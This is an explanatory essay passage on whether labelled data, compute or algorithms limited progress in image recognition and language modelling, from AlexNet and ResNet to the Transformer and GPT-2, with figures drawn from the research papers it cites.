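AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit connected to every unit of the layer below. It had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many weights as a document-reading network that Yann LeCun had described in 1998. The two designs were otherwise similar. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), describes how they trained AlexNet.

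Even 1.2 million labels were few for a network with 60 million weights. Choosing one category out of 1,000 conveys about ten bits of information, so all the labels together conveyed about 12 million bits. Krizhevsky and his colleagues therefore made more training examples from the same photographs. They shrank each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random crops of 224 by 224, half of them mirrored, which gave up to 2,048 overlapping versions of every image. They also varied the colours slightly. They write that without the crops and mirror images, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks.

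Training made about 90 passes through the photographs and took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 GPUs, gaming cards that had launched at about $500 each. Running one image through the network takes about 1.4 billion operations, and training on it takes about three times that, so the whole run took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At full speed, the two GPUs could have done this in under two days. According to Understanding AI, GPUs were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, but Cireşan and colleagues had measured a speedup of 10 to 60 times for similar networks in 2011. By their figures, one ordinary processor would have needed between four months and two years.

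The team's results on the 2012 contest show what further data and further compute were each worth.

| Version | Labelled images used | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.2 million | 18.2% |
| Five networks, predictions averaged | 1.2 million | 16.4% |
| One network with an extra layer, pre-trained on all of ImageNet | 15 million | 16.6% |
| The five networks and two pre-trained ones, averaged | 15 million | 15.3% |

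The version of AlexNet that won the contest was trained on extra data. The official results (ImageNet, 2012) also list a version that used only the supplied data, which would still have won by almost ten percentage points. The runner-up, a team called ISI, combined several classifiers that used hand-designed features and had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet's victory therefore did not depend on having more labels than its rivals.

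### What the new methods contributed

AlexNet's advantage over older programs could have come from its size, which required the GPUs, or from new methods. Krizhevsky and his colleagues measured the effects of several of its components on the 2010 version of the contest. On that version, the finished network had a top-1 error (counting only the program's best guess) of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 45.7% and 25.7% for the best earlier published program.

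| Component | Top-1 error falls by | Top-5 error falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many feature maps, on two GPUs instead of one | 1.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Scaling each unit's output by that of its neighbours | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Random colour changes in training | more than 1 point | not given |
| Overlapping regions when summarising a layer | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |
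| Keeping a middle convolutional layer | about 2 points | not given |

None of these components accounts for more than a quarter of the lead over the older programs. The figures can't be reliably added together, because removing two components at once can do more or less damage than the sum of removing each separately. The first figure probably understates the value of a larger network, because the one-GPU network kept its last convolutional layer at full size, which gave the two networks about the same number of weights.

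The two methods that probably mattered most are missing from the table. The first was rectified units, which earlier work had already introduced. They reduced the compute needed for training: a small network with rectified units reached a given training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster than one with tanh units. If tanh units had slowed AlexNet as much, each run would have taken more than a month, and its designers say they could not have experimented with such large networks. The second was dropout, which AlexNet used in two of its layers. Without dropout the network overfitted substantially, but using it roughly doubled the number of training steps, so it took extra compute to make up for scarce labels. Krizhevsky and his colleagues don't give an error rate without either method, so their experiments don't show how much of the lead came from algorithms.

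### Compute without labels

A few months before AlexNet, a team from Google and Stanford had used far more compute, but with unlabelled images. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a nine-layer network with a billion weights on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. The network was an autoencoder, which turns an image into a set of features and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It was trained to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many features at once. Each unit took input from only a small region, as in a convolutional network, but every region had its own weights.

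One unit responded to faces, although the network had been trained without face labels. Used alone as a face detector, it classified 81.7% of test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". When the team removed images with faces from the training set, the best unit's accuracy was only 72.5%, so the network had learned about faces from the videos.

The team then tested the network on ImageNet, where it named the right category out of about 20,000 for 15.8% of images, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. This score isn't directly comparable with AlexNet's 84.7%, because AlexNet had five guesses among 1,000 categories, while this network had one guess among 20,000. Random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time on AlexNet's test and 0.005% of the time on this one. The 15.8% result also relied on labels. After the unlabelled training, which also included ImageNet's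 own pictures, Le and colleagues added a classifier and adjusted the whole network on labelled ImageNet photographs, using 2,000 machines for a week.

They also trained the same network on the labelled images alone, which shows how much the unlabelled images had added. On the 20,000-category test, accuracy was 13.6% without the unlabelled images and 15.8% with them, so about two thirds of the improvement over the previous best came without them. On an older version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, accuracy was 16.1% without them and 19.2% with them. The previous best was 16.7%, so the network beat it only when it used the unlabelled images.

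The older version also allows a fairer comparison with AlexNet, because Krizhevsky and his colleagues used it too. Their network, with one extra layer, named the right category for 32.6% of images in a single guess, against 19.2% for Google's. Both teams trained on half the images and tested on the other half, but they split the images differently. Google's network had far more weights and used far more hardware, but it lacked AlexNet's shared weights, rectified units and dropout. A very large supply of processors therefore could not make up for a less suitable design, though the comparison can't show which of the missing features made the difference.

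Within a year, networks of that scale could be trained cheaply. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing), trained a similar network with 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days on three machines with four GPUs each. Connecting the GPUs was the hard part. A GPU could compute a gradient for 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but copying the result to another machine over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds. The team installed much faster connections and gave each GPU a different part of the network to reduce the data the GPUs had to exchange.

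They then used 16 machines to train a network of more than 11 billion weights in about three days. The table shows how accurate the best single unit in each network is as a detector. Guessing is right for about 65% of images in every case.

| Object | Le and colleagues, 1 billion weights | Coates and colleagues, 1.8 billion | Coates and colleagues, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
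| Bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

A sixfold increase in network size made all three detectors worse. This surprised Coates and colleagues, who suggested that networks this large might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis. Adding non-linear functions and tuning the settings extensively improved the figures only slightly. The best single unit's performance is a crude measure of what a network has learned, but the experiment relaxed the limit on compute with nearly the same images and method, and results did not improve. This result and the Google network's loss to AlexNet support moderate confidence that compute alone was not enough either.

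### How many labels AlexNet needed

In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (2016), Huh, Agrawal and Efros at Berkeley tested how AlexNet's accuracy depended on the number of labelled images. They trained the same network from scratch on 50, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 images from each of the contest's 1,000 categories. Accuracy on ImageNet rose steadily with the number of images and had not levelled off at the full set. Halving the collection would therefore have made AlexNet's contest entry less accurate, but not useless.

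For other tasks the full collection mattered much less. Researchers had begun to pre-train networks on ImageNet for problems with fewer labels, such as finding the objects in PASCAL's photographs. On that task, a network pre-trained on 1,000 images per category had a mean average precision of 58.3%, compared with 57.0% for 500 images, 54.6% for 250, and 41.3% for a network that started from random weights. A quarter of the contest's images gave over three quarters of the benefit. The network also didn't need such fine categories. When the researchers merged the 1,000 labels into 127 broader ones and kept all the images, the score fell only to 55.5%.

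These results suggest that Li aimed for a larger dataset than was necessary for learning general visual features. To show that deep networks worked, 250,000 photographs might have been enough, and a well-funded laboratory could perhaps have collected that many earlier. But such a dataset would still have been five times the size of CIFAR-10, with a hundred times as many categories.

Huh and colleagues also review attempts to do without careful labels. Researchers had trained networks to predict missing parts of an image, its colours or the accompanying sound. By 2016, several of these networks had come close to ImageNet pre-training, but none had beaten it. Another group had used 100 million Flickr photographs and the tags users had given them. That collection was almost a hundred times as large as the contest's, yet it gave no substantial improvement.

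### Labels first, then compute

In 2012, researchers without GPUs could use ordinary processors instead, but they had no substitute for labelled data. Google used thousands of processor cores rather than two gaming GPUs, and its network still beat the earlier programs on the 20,000-category test without any unlabelled pre-training. No amount of unlabelled video replaced ImageNet, then or in the next four years. GPU users had run short of labelled photographs even before anyone trained a large network on ImageNet. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Cireşan and colleagues gained almost nothing from tripling the number of feature maps, and nothing from adding more.

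Labelled data were probably the limiting input for recognising ordinary photographs until ImageNet appeared in 2009. Confidence is moderate because the field may instead have lacked a good method for learning from unlabelled images, which were already plentiful.

Once ImageNet existed, adding compute was a more practical way to reduce error than collecting more labels. Averaging five networks instead of using one lowered AlexNet's error by 1.8 points and took five times the computation, or about four weeks on the same two GPUs. Pre-training on more than twelve times as many labelled images lowered it by 1.6 points, though an extra layer contributed some of that gain. Those additional labels had taken Li's laboratory up to two years and strained its budget. The Toronto team could download them for free but needed more GPU time to use them, so both improvements required more compute. This supports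 moderate confidence that compute was the limiting input in 2012 for a team that already had a suitable network. From 2010 until then, ImageNet and programmable GPUs were both available, and the missing input was a team that combined them.

The people closest to the events mostly credit both inputs. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher who had doubted neural networks, gave much of the credit for AlexNet to "big data" and "big computation", along with technical innovations such as rectified units. He thought that PASCAL and Caltech 101 had been too small to train such a network. Hinton had apparently thought so too. When Malik suggested using PASCAL to convince the sceptics in 2011, Hinton objected that it had too few images, and Malik proposed ImageNet. Li, who had reason to emphasise the data because it was her own contribution, described 2012 as the moment when neural networks,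 big data and GPU computing "converged for the first time".

In 2012, AlexNet's designers wrote that GPU memory and training time were the main limits on the size of their network, and that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve its results. When a journal reprinted the paper in 2017, they added that Li's group had supplied "the essential missing ingredient", a labelled dataset large enough to show what neural networks could do. The two statements are compatible because the first describes the limits on a team that already had ImageNet, and the second refers to the years before ImageNet existed.

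## What drove image recognition after 2012?

Error in the ImageNet contest kept falling after AlexNet, although the contest supplied the same training set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs throughout. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning top-5 error as 16.4% in 2012 (for AlexNet without extra data), 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification task. A trained person gets about 5% of the images wrong. Additional labels can't explain the improvement, so it came from compute, algorithms or both.

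The winning networks also became much deeper. AlexNet had eight layers, GoogLeNet had 22 in 2014, and ResNet had 152 in 2015. Deeper networks need more computation, which faster GPUs could supply, but beyond a certain depth, adding layers made networks worse.

### Why deeper networks got worse

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2015) compared two "plain" networks trained on ImageNet, in which each layer feeds only the next. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.94%, and the 34-layer one had 28.54%. The deeper network also had higher error on its own training images throughout training, so overfitting did not cause the gap, and more photographs would not have closed it.

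The 34-layer network could have done at least as well as the 18-layer one. Inserting 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged into the trained 18-layer network would produce a 34-layer network with exactly the same error. Gradient descent therefore failed to find weights that good, even though they existed. Kaiming He and colleagues also tried three times as many training steps, and the problem remained. The 34-layer network already used twice as much arithmetic per image, so neither way of using more compute helped.

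Vanishing gradients, the obvious explanation, were probably not the cause. These networks used batch normalisation, a method from earlier in 2015, and He and colleagues checked that the gradients stayed at a healthy size.

### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, rescaled the signals inside a network during training. Each training step uses a small batch of images. For each unit, the program takes the summed input x for every image in the batch, finds the mean μ and variance s² of these values, and computes

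x̂ = (x − μ)/√(s² + ε), followed by y = γx̂ + β.

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, so it can restore a different scale or offset where that is useful. Suppose a batch of four images gives the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, and the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the weights were a hundred times larger, the raw values would be 200, 400, 600 and 800, but the normalised values would be the same. Badly scaled weights therefore do much less harm. After training, the program uses fixed averages instead of the batch's own mean and variance, so the answer for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

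Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on a variant of GoogLeNet.

| Version | Training steps to reach 72.2% top-1 accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also with a learning rate 5 times higher and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a learning rate 30 times higher | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

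Ioffe and Szegedy claim 14 times fewer steps in their abstract, but that figure includes the effect of other changes, such as removing dropout. Normalisation alone cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.3. It also made higher learning rates possible, which move the weights further at each step. Without normalisation, the original network's weights grew without limit at five times the usual learning rate.

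A version with sigmoid units reached 69.8% accuracy with normalisation and the other changes, while the original network with sigmoid units never did better than guessing. This is further evidence that deep sigmoid networks had lacked a training method, not just training time.

Six normalised networks together had a top-5 error of 4.82%. This beat the human figure ten months before ResNet, which the textbook credits with being the first to do so.

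As with pre-training, researchers found that batch normalisation worked before they understood why. Its inventors were probably wrong to think that it helped by keeping each layer's inputs stable while the layers below it changed. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) added changing random noise after the normalisation to destabilise those inputs, and the networks trained almost as well. They found that normalisation makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change, so the gradient remains a good guide over a longer distance and the program can take larger steps.

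### Residual connections

Batch normalisation allowed networks with tens of layers to start learning, but the 34-layer plain network had it and still did worse than the shallower one. He and colleagues' remedy was to add a shortcut around every two or three layers. If x is the input to such a block and F(x) is what its layers compute, the block's output is

y = F(x) + x.

The layers now learn only the change to make to x. If the best change is none, gradient descent only has to push their weights towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input exactly. The shortcut has no weights of its own and requires only an addition. A plain and a residual network of the same depth therefore have the same number of weights and use almost the same arithmetic, which makes the comparison between them unusually clean.

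| Layers | Multiply-adds per image | Plain, top-1 error | Residual, top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.54% | 25.03% |

Shortcuts made almost no difference at 18 layers and cut the error by 3.5 points at 34 layers. The error kept falling in larger residual networks, reaching 21.43% with 152 layers. Shortcuts may reduce the difficulty of training deeper networks without removing it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) found that, in simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training error by 3.54 without shortcuts and by 1.51 with them.

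Comparisons with earlier networks also suggest that architecture was the limit. VGG-16, which came close to winning in 2014, used 15.3 billion multiply-adds per image and had a top-1 error of 28.07%. The 34-layer residual network's error was three points lower, with less than a quarter of the arithmetic. VGG-16 also lacked batch normalisation, so the gap reflects several improvements together.

But the 152-layer ResNet also used about 20 times as much compute as AlexNet. It trained for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images each, which comes to roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. The new architecture made it worthwhile to use that much compute on the same photographs.

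The shortage of images soon became a problem on a smaller data set, CIFAR-10. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,202 layers on its 50,000 training images. The network's training error was below 0.1%, but it got 7.93% of the test images wrong, compared with 6.43% for a network with 110 layers. They attributed the larger network's higher test error to overfitting.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

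In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute 15 published networks needed to match AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet. They retrained the networks at OpenAI, mostly from public code.

Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period. AlexNet needed 90 passes through the training photographs. GoogLeNet, in 2014, used 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass but needed 11 times fewer passes. EfficientNet, the most efficient network in 2019, needed four passes, each with half as much arithmetic as one of AlexNet's.

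Hernandez and Brown credit batch normalisation, residual connections, sparser connections between units, automated searches for good architectures and a better choice of network size. The list is partly a judgement, since they tested only a few of the components separately. When they removed batch normalisation from one efficient design, they couldn't get the network to learn.

The factor of 44 depends on how the networks were trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly for the newer networks, which often improved their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. But nobody had designed those networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, and tuning them to do so could only have increased the factor.

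### Why the order matters when dividing the credit

It is harder to divide an improvement between algorithms and compute, because the value of one depends on the other. Residual networks are a small example. Replacing an 18-layer plain network with a 34-layer residual network lowered the error by 2.91 percentage points. The added depth doubled the arithmetic, so depth can stand for compute and the shortcut connections for algorithms.

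| Order of the changes | Credit to depth | Credit to shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Depth first, then shortcuts | −0.60 | 3.51 |
| Shortcuts first, then depth | 2.85 | 0.06 |
| Average | 1.125 | 1.785 |

If depth is added first, results get worse, so shortcuts get more than 100% of the credit. If shortcuts are added first, depth gets 98%. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages the credit over all possible orders, which gives 39% to depth and 61% to shortcuts.

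The Shapley shares always add up to the whole improvement, but they don't show which input was limiting. Adding depth alone to the plain 18-layer network would have made it worse, and adding shortcuts alone would have made almost no difference. Nearly all the gain came from combining the two, and the Shapley value splits a joint gain evenly between them.

### A statistical estimate

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this rule to a data set of 124 image networks tested on ImageNet. They took at most three networks from any paper and left out later re-implementations and networks that a computer search had designed. Where a paper didn't report its compute, they estimated it with Epoch AI's two methods. They then fitted the formula

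accuracy = S(C) × S(D), where S is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute),

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images).

Accuracy here is top-1. Compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet, and the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 61%, compared with its real accuracy of about 63%. With ten times the compute the formula gives 66%, and with ten times the images only 62%. Because the two parts multiply, a shortage in either one limits how much the other can raise accuracy.

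Algorithms appear in the formula only through the year of publication. Each later year raises C as much as multiplying the compute by 2.8 would. It raises D much less, by an amount that Erdil and Besiroglu can't distinguish from zero. After allowing for uncertainty in the coefficients, they estimate that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months.

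To divide the credit for the improvement from one network to another among year, compute and data, they changed these factors one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averaged the results. ViT-e, in the table, is a much larger Transformer network trained on far more images.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
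| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

*Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) attributes roughly 45% of the overall improvement in image recognition to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. Across the 11 pairs of models compared, the share due to algorithms ranged from 25% to 71% and was larger in the early years. None of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 is attributed to data because both networks trained on the same photographs, though more photographs might still have helped.

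The exact shares are uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu report that quite different sets of coefficients fit their data about equally well, and they had too few early networks to test whether progress was steady. The formula also counts anything else that improved over time, such as tuning, as algorithmic progress. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The fall in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 is listed as 23.7 points, but the figures for other pairs of networks imply 13.8.

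Another problem is that the organisations with the most compute or data may also have had the best algorithms. For language models, *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compares such statistical estimates with experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, and suggests that the estimates overstate the pace of algorithmic progress about ninefold. The factor may differ for images, but Erdil and Besiroglu used a similar method.

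The case for architecture doesn't depend on these shares. The plain and residual networks differed almost only in their shortcuts, and Hernandez and Brown's retrained networks support the same conclusion. This evidence strongly supports the claim that networks of more than about 20 layers lacked a suitable architecture until 2015. It moderately supports the broader claim that architecture was the limiting input in image recognition from 2012 to 2015, because compute also grew a great deal.

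### Why the pace depends on the target

Erdil and Besiroglu warn that Hernandez and Brown's method can give rates that differ about tenfold, depending on the target accuracy chosen.

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Newer algorithms save only a moderate amount of compute on easy accuracy targets, because an older network can reach them with some extra compute. On hard targets the saving can be unlimited, because an older network may never reach them. In the fitted formula, accuracy can't exceed a ceiling, S(D), no matter how much compute is added. With ImageNet's photographs and the algorithms of 2012, that ceiling is 86%. By 2022 it had risen only to 88%.

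Nearly all of the tenfold range comes from the 88% target. For targets between 60% and 84%, the rate varies by less than half. Hernandez and Brown found similar halving times for matching the accuracy of AlexNet (16 months) and ResNet-50 (17 months). The warning therefore matters most near the highest accuracy a data set allows, where the effects of compute, algorithms and data are hardest to separate.

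Forecasters still use Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its rate for computer vision from it. Most newer measurements cover other systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares AI models that reach the same capability and finds compute savings between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method quite unreliable.

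*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on language models in which the largest algorithmic gains grew with compute. Residual connections in image networks fit this pattern, since they improved accuracy by 0.06 points at 18 layers and 3.51 at 34. In the language-model experiments, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold compute saving, but the combined improvements saved only 7.9-fold. If image networks behave the same way, no single rate describes their algorithmic progress, and combining separate estimates for batch normalisation, residual connections and other improvements would overstate the total gain.

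### 300 million noisy labels

Between 2012 and 2017, networks had grown larger and GPUs more powerful, but the largest public collections of labelled photographs had hardly grown. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of more data using an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels using web pages and users' behaviour, and about 20% were wrong. For instance, a tortoise could be put in the same category as tortoiseshell glasses.

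A 101-layer ResNet was pre-trained on a dataset with more than 200 times as many images as the ImageNet training set, then trained further on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. The extra images thus raised accuracy by 1.7 points. Kaiming He and colleagues had gained 1.4 points by going from 50 to 152 layers, which took three times the arithmetic.

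The images helped more with finding objects in a scene. Average precision on COCO, a standard test of this task, rose from 34.3 to 36.7. Sun and colleagues repeated the pre-training with 10, 30 and 100 million images and found that performance on this task, and on marking out the exact shape of objects, grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase produced about the same gain. The survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that another team found the same pattern with Instagram photographs and their hashtags.

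Only a large enough network could take full advantage of the extra images. On COCO, they improved a 50-layer ResNet by 1.87 points and a 152-layer one by 3. This may explain why 100 million Flickr photographs had helped so little in earlier experiments, which used AlexNet and VGG. Sun and colleagues also suggest that the Flickr tags were noisier and the pictures less varied.

Compute also limited the experiment. Training took two months on 50 GPUs and ended after four of the ten planned passes through the images, while the results were still improving. The reported figures therefore probably understate how much the images helped.

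Adding categories made little difference. With 30 million images, a network trained on about 1,000 categories scored 31.2 on COCO, and one trained on all 18,000 scored 31.9. The labels didn't have to be clean either. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), a collection of nearly 3 billion images with partly automatic labels gave better results than the 300-million-image collection, even without a larger network. The advantage appeared before the network had seen every image in the smaller collection once, so it did not come only from repeating images less often.

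By 2017, careful hand labelling no longer limited a company that could collect images and rough labels automatically. Sun and colleagues argued that better networks had stopped bringing substantial gains because ImageNet was now too small for them. This supports moderate confidence that the number of training images had begun to limit progress, though a network needed both more layers and months of GPU time to benefit from more images. University researchers faced a more basic shortage of images because Google's collection was not public.

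## Why did language models need the Transformer to exploit web text?

Image recognition had run short of labels twice, but a language model needs none, because it estimates the next word in a text and the text itself contains the right answer. Web text was also plentiful long before 2017. In 2007, Google researchers built a language model from about two trillion words of web text by counting how often short runs of words occurred. Yet most neural language models of the following decade were trained on a billion words or fewer. The usual architecture was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which made poor use of distant words and of chips that compute in parallel. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, made better use of both.

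### Text supplies its own answers

Suppose a text contains the words "she put the kettle on the stove". From everything before "stove", the network computes a probability for each token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary. If "stove" has a probability of 0.25, the error is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39; at 0.5, it would be about 0.69. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make "stove" more likely in that position. A text of 1,000 tokens provides 999 such examples, and nobody has to label them.

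The average error over many tokens is called the loss. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the network is choosing between. A loss of 5.3 means a perplexity of about 200. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because human writing isn't entirely predictable.

To predict text well, a network has to learn more than which words are common. For example, it needs grammar and a fact about Australia to finish "the capital of Australia is". This knowledge carries over when researchers adapt the pre-trained network to another task.

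### Why LSTMs made poor use of chips and context

An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At position t it computes

h_t = F(h_(t−1), x_t),

where x_t is the current token and F is the same learned function at every position. The state at position 500 depends on the state at position 499, so a chip can't start on it until it has finished all the earlier ones. This chain leaves much of a GPU idle. Researchers could process many texts side by side, but Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, point out that memory limits how many long sequences fit on a chip together.

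The chain also makes it hard to learn from distant words. For word 1 to influence the prediction of word 500, information about it must persist through 499 updates, and the gradient must pass back through the same updates without vanishing. In effect the network is hundreds of layers deep. An LSTM has gates that let information pass through almost unchanged, which reduces the vanishing gradient problem but doesn't eliminate it. In 2018 Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues at Stanford altered the earlier words in a text and measured how much worse an LSTM's predictions became. The network used about 200 tokens of context on average, but the order of the words made almost no difference beyond the nearest 50.

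### How attention works

Attention connects every position in a sequence directly to every other one. Translation systems had already added it to LSTMs. Vaswani and colleagues removed the LSTM and kept the attention. One attention layer in their smaller network works as follows.

1. Each token starts as a list of 512 numbers, called a vector. The program adds a pattern of sine and cosine values that marks the token's position, because attention by itself ignores word order.
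2. Learned matrices turn each vector into three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine which positions match, and values carry the information that passes between them.
3. For every pair of positions, the program multiplies the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides this score by √d, where d is the length of the key.
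4. A function called softmax turns the scores for each position into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight for score s is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all positions.
5. The output at each position is the average of all the values, using these weights.

If the queries, keys and values are the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V.

If a position can draw on three words, with keys of length 4 and raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, dividing the scores by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three values were the single numbers 10, 4 and 0, the output would be their weighted sum, about 7.6. Without the division, scores would grow with the length of the keys and push softmax into its flat regions, where gradients almost vanish, as they do in a saturated sigmoid unit.

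Each layer runs eight such calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices, so that they can pick up different relations between words. After attention, a small network with rectified units processes each position separately. Each of these two parts has a residual connection around it, as in ResNet.

To train a Transformer to predict the next token, the program sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each prediction then depends only on the tokens before it. Because the whole text is already in memory, the program can train on every position at once. Predictions can be made in parallel only during training, because a Transformer generating new text has to produce one token at a time.

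Attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence for short texts but more for long ones. For n tokens and vectors of length d, an attention layer takes on the order of n²·d operations and a recurrent layer, such as an LSTM's, takes n·d². With d = 512 and a sentence of 50 tokens, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence. The two are equal at 512 tokens. But a recurrent layer must do its work in n successive steps, whereas attention does it in a few multiplications of large matrices, the operation at which GPUs had shown their greatest advantage in 2009.

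### From translation to GPT-2

The Transformer was first tested on translation, which does need human-made examples. Vaswani and colleagues used public collections of 4.5 million English–German and 36 million English–French sentence pairs. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

| System | German score | German training (FLOP) | French score | French training (FLOP) |
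|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Smaller Transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Larger Transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

*MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes GNMT, Google's translation system, as two stacks of eight layers, each with 1,024 LSTM cells. The smaller Transformer beat GNMT on German translation with a seventh of the compute, after training for 12 hours on eight GPUs. On French, the smaller Transformer did worse than both rival systems, but the larger one beat them with about a sixth of their compute.

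ConvS2S also processes all positions in parallel, but the smaller Transformer beat it on English-to-German translation with about a third of the compute, so parallel training alone can't explain the result. In a convolutional network, the number of operations needed to relate two words grows with the distance between them. The compute figures are rough because they come from multiplying training time by the estimated speed of the chips, which counts idle time as well as useful work.

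In 2018 and 2019 three Transformers moved from sentence pairs to plain text.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI, 2018) | 117 million | about 7,000 unpublished books | about 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT, larger version (Google, 2018) | 340 million | books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | order of 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages, 40 gigabytes | order of 10²¹ |

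OpenAI trained GPT to predict the next token, then adapted it to tasks such as answering questions. BERT's training instead hid about 15% of the tokens, and the model filled them in using the words on both sides. GPT-2 went back to predicting the next token and was the only one of the three trained on the open web. OpenAI kept only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had approved of, because much of the rest was unreadable.

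OpenAI also tested how much GPT's performance depended on its pre-training text and on its architecture. The full system averaged 74.7 across a set of language tasks. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, also pre-trained on the books, lowered the score to 69.1, while keeping the Transformer but skipping the pre-training lowered it to 59.9. An LSTM could therefore gain substantially from unlabelled text, and in this test the text mattered more than the architecture. The comparison between architectures is rough because the LSTM had one layer and the Transformer had twelve.

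GPT used less compute than GNMT's French model had used two years earlier. The compute and books needed for GPT both existed by 2016, so the architecture, or the decision to try it on plain text, was more likely what was missing. The largest version of GPT-2, by contrast, still underfitted its web pages, meaning that a bigger network or longer training would have reduced the loss further.

### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

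The compute-equivalent gain of a new algorithm is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. Many studies treat this gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of compute because it may change with the size of the training run. If the old algorithm reaches some loss with compute C, and the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain.

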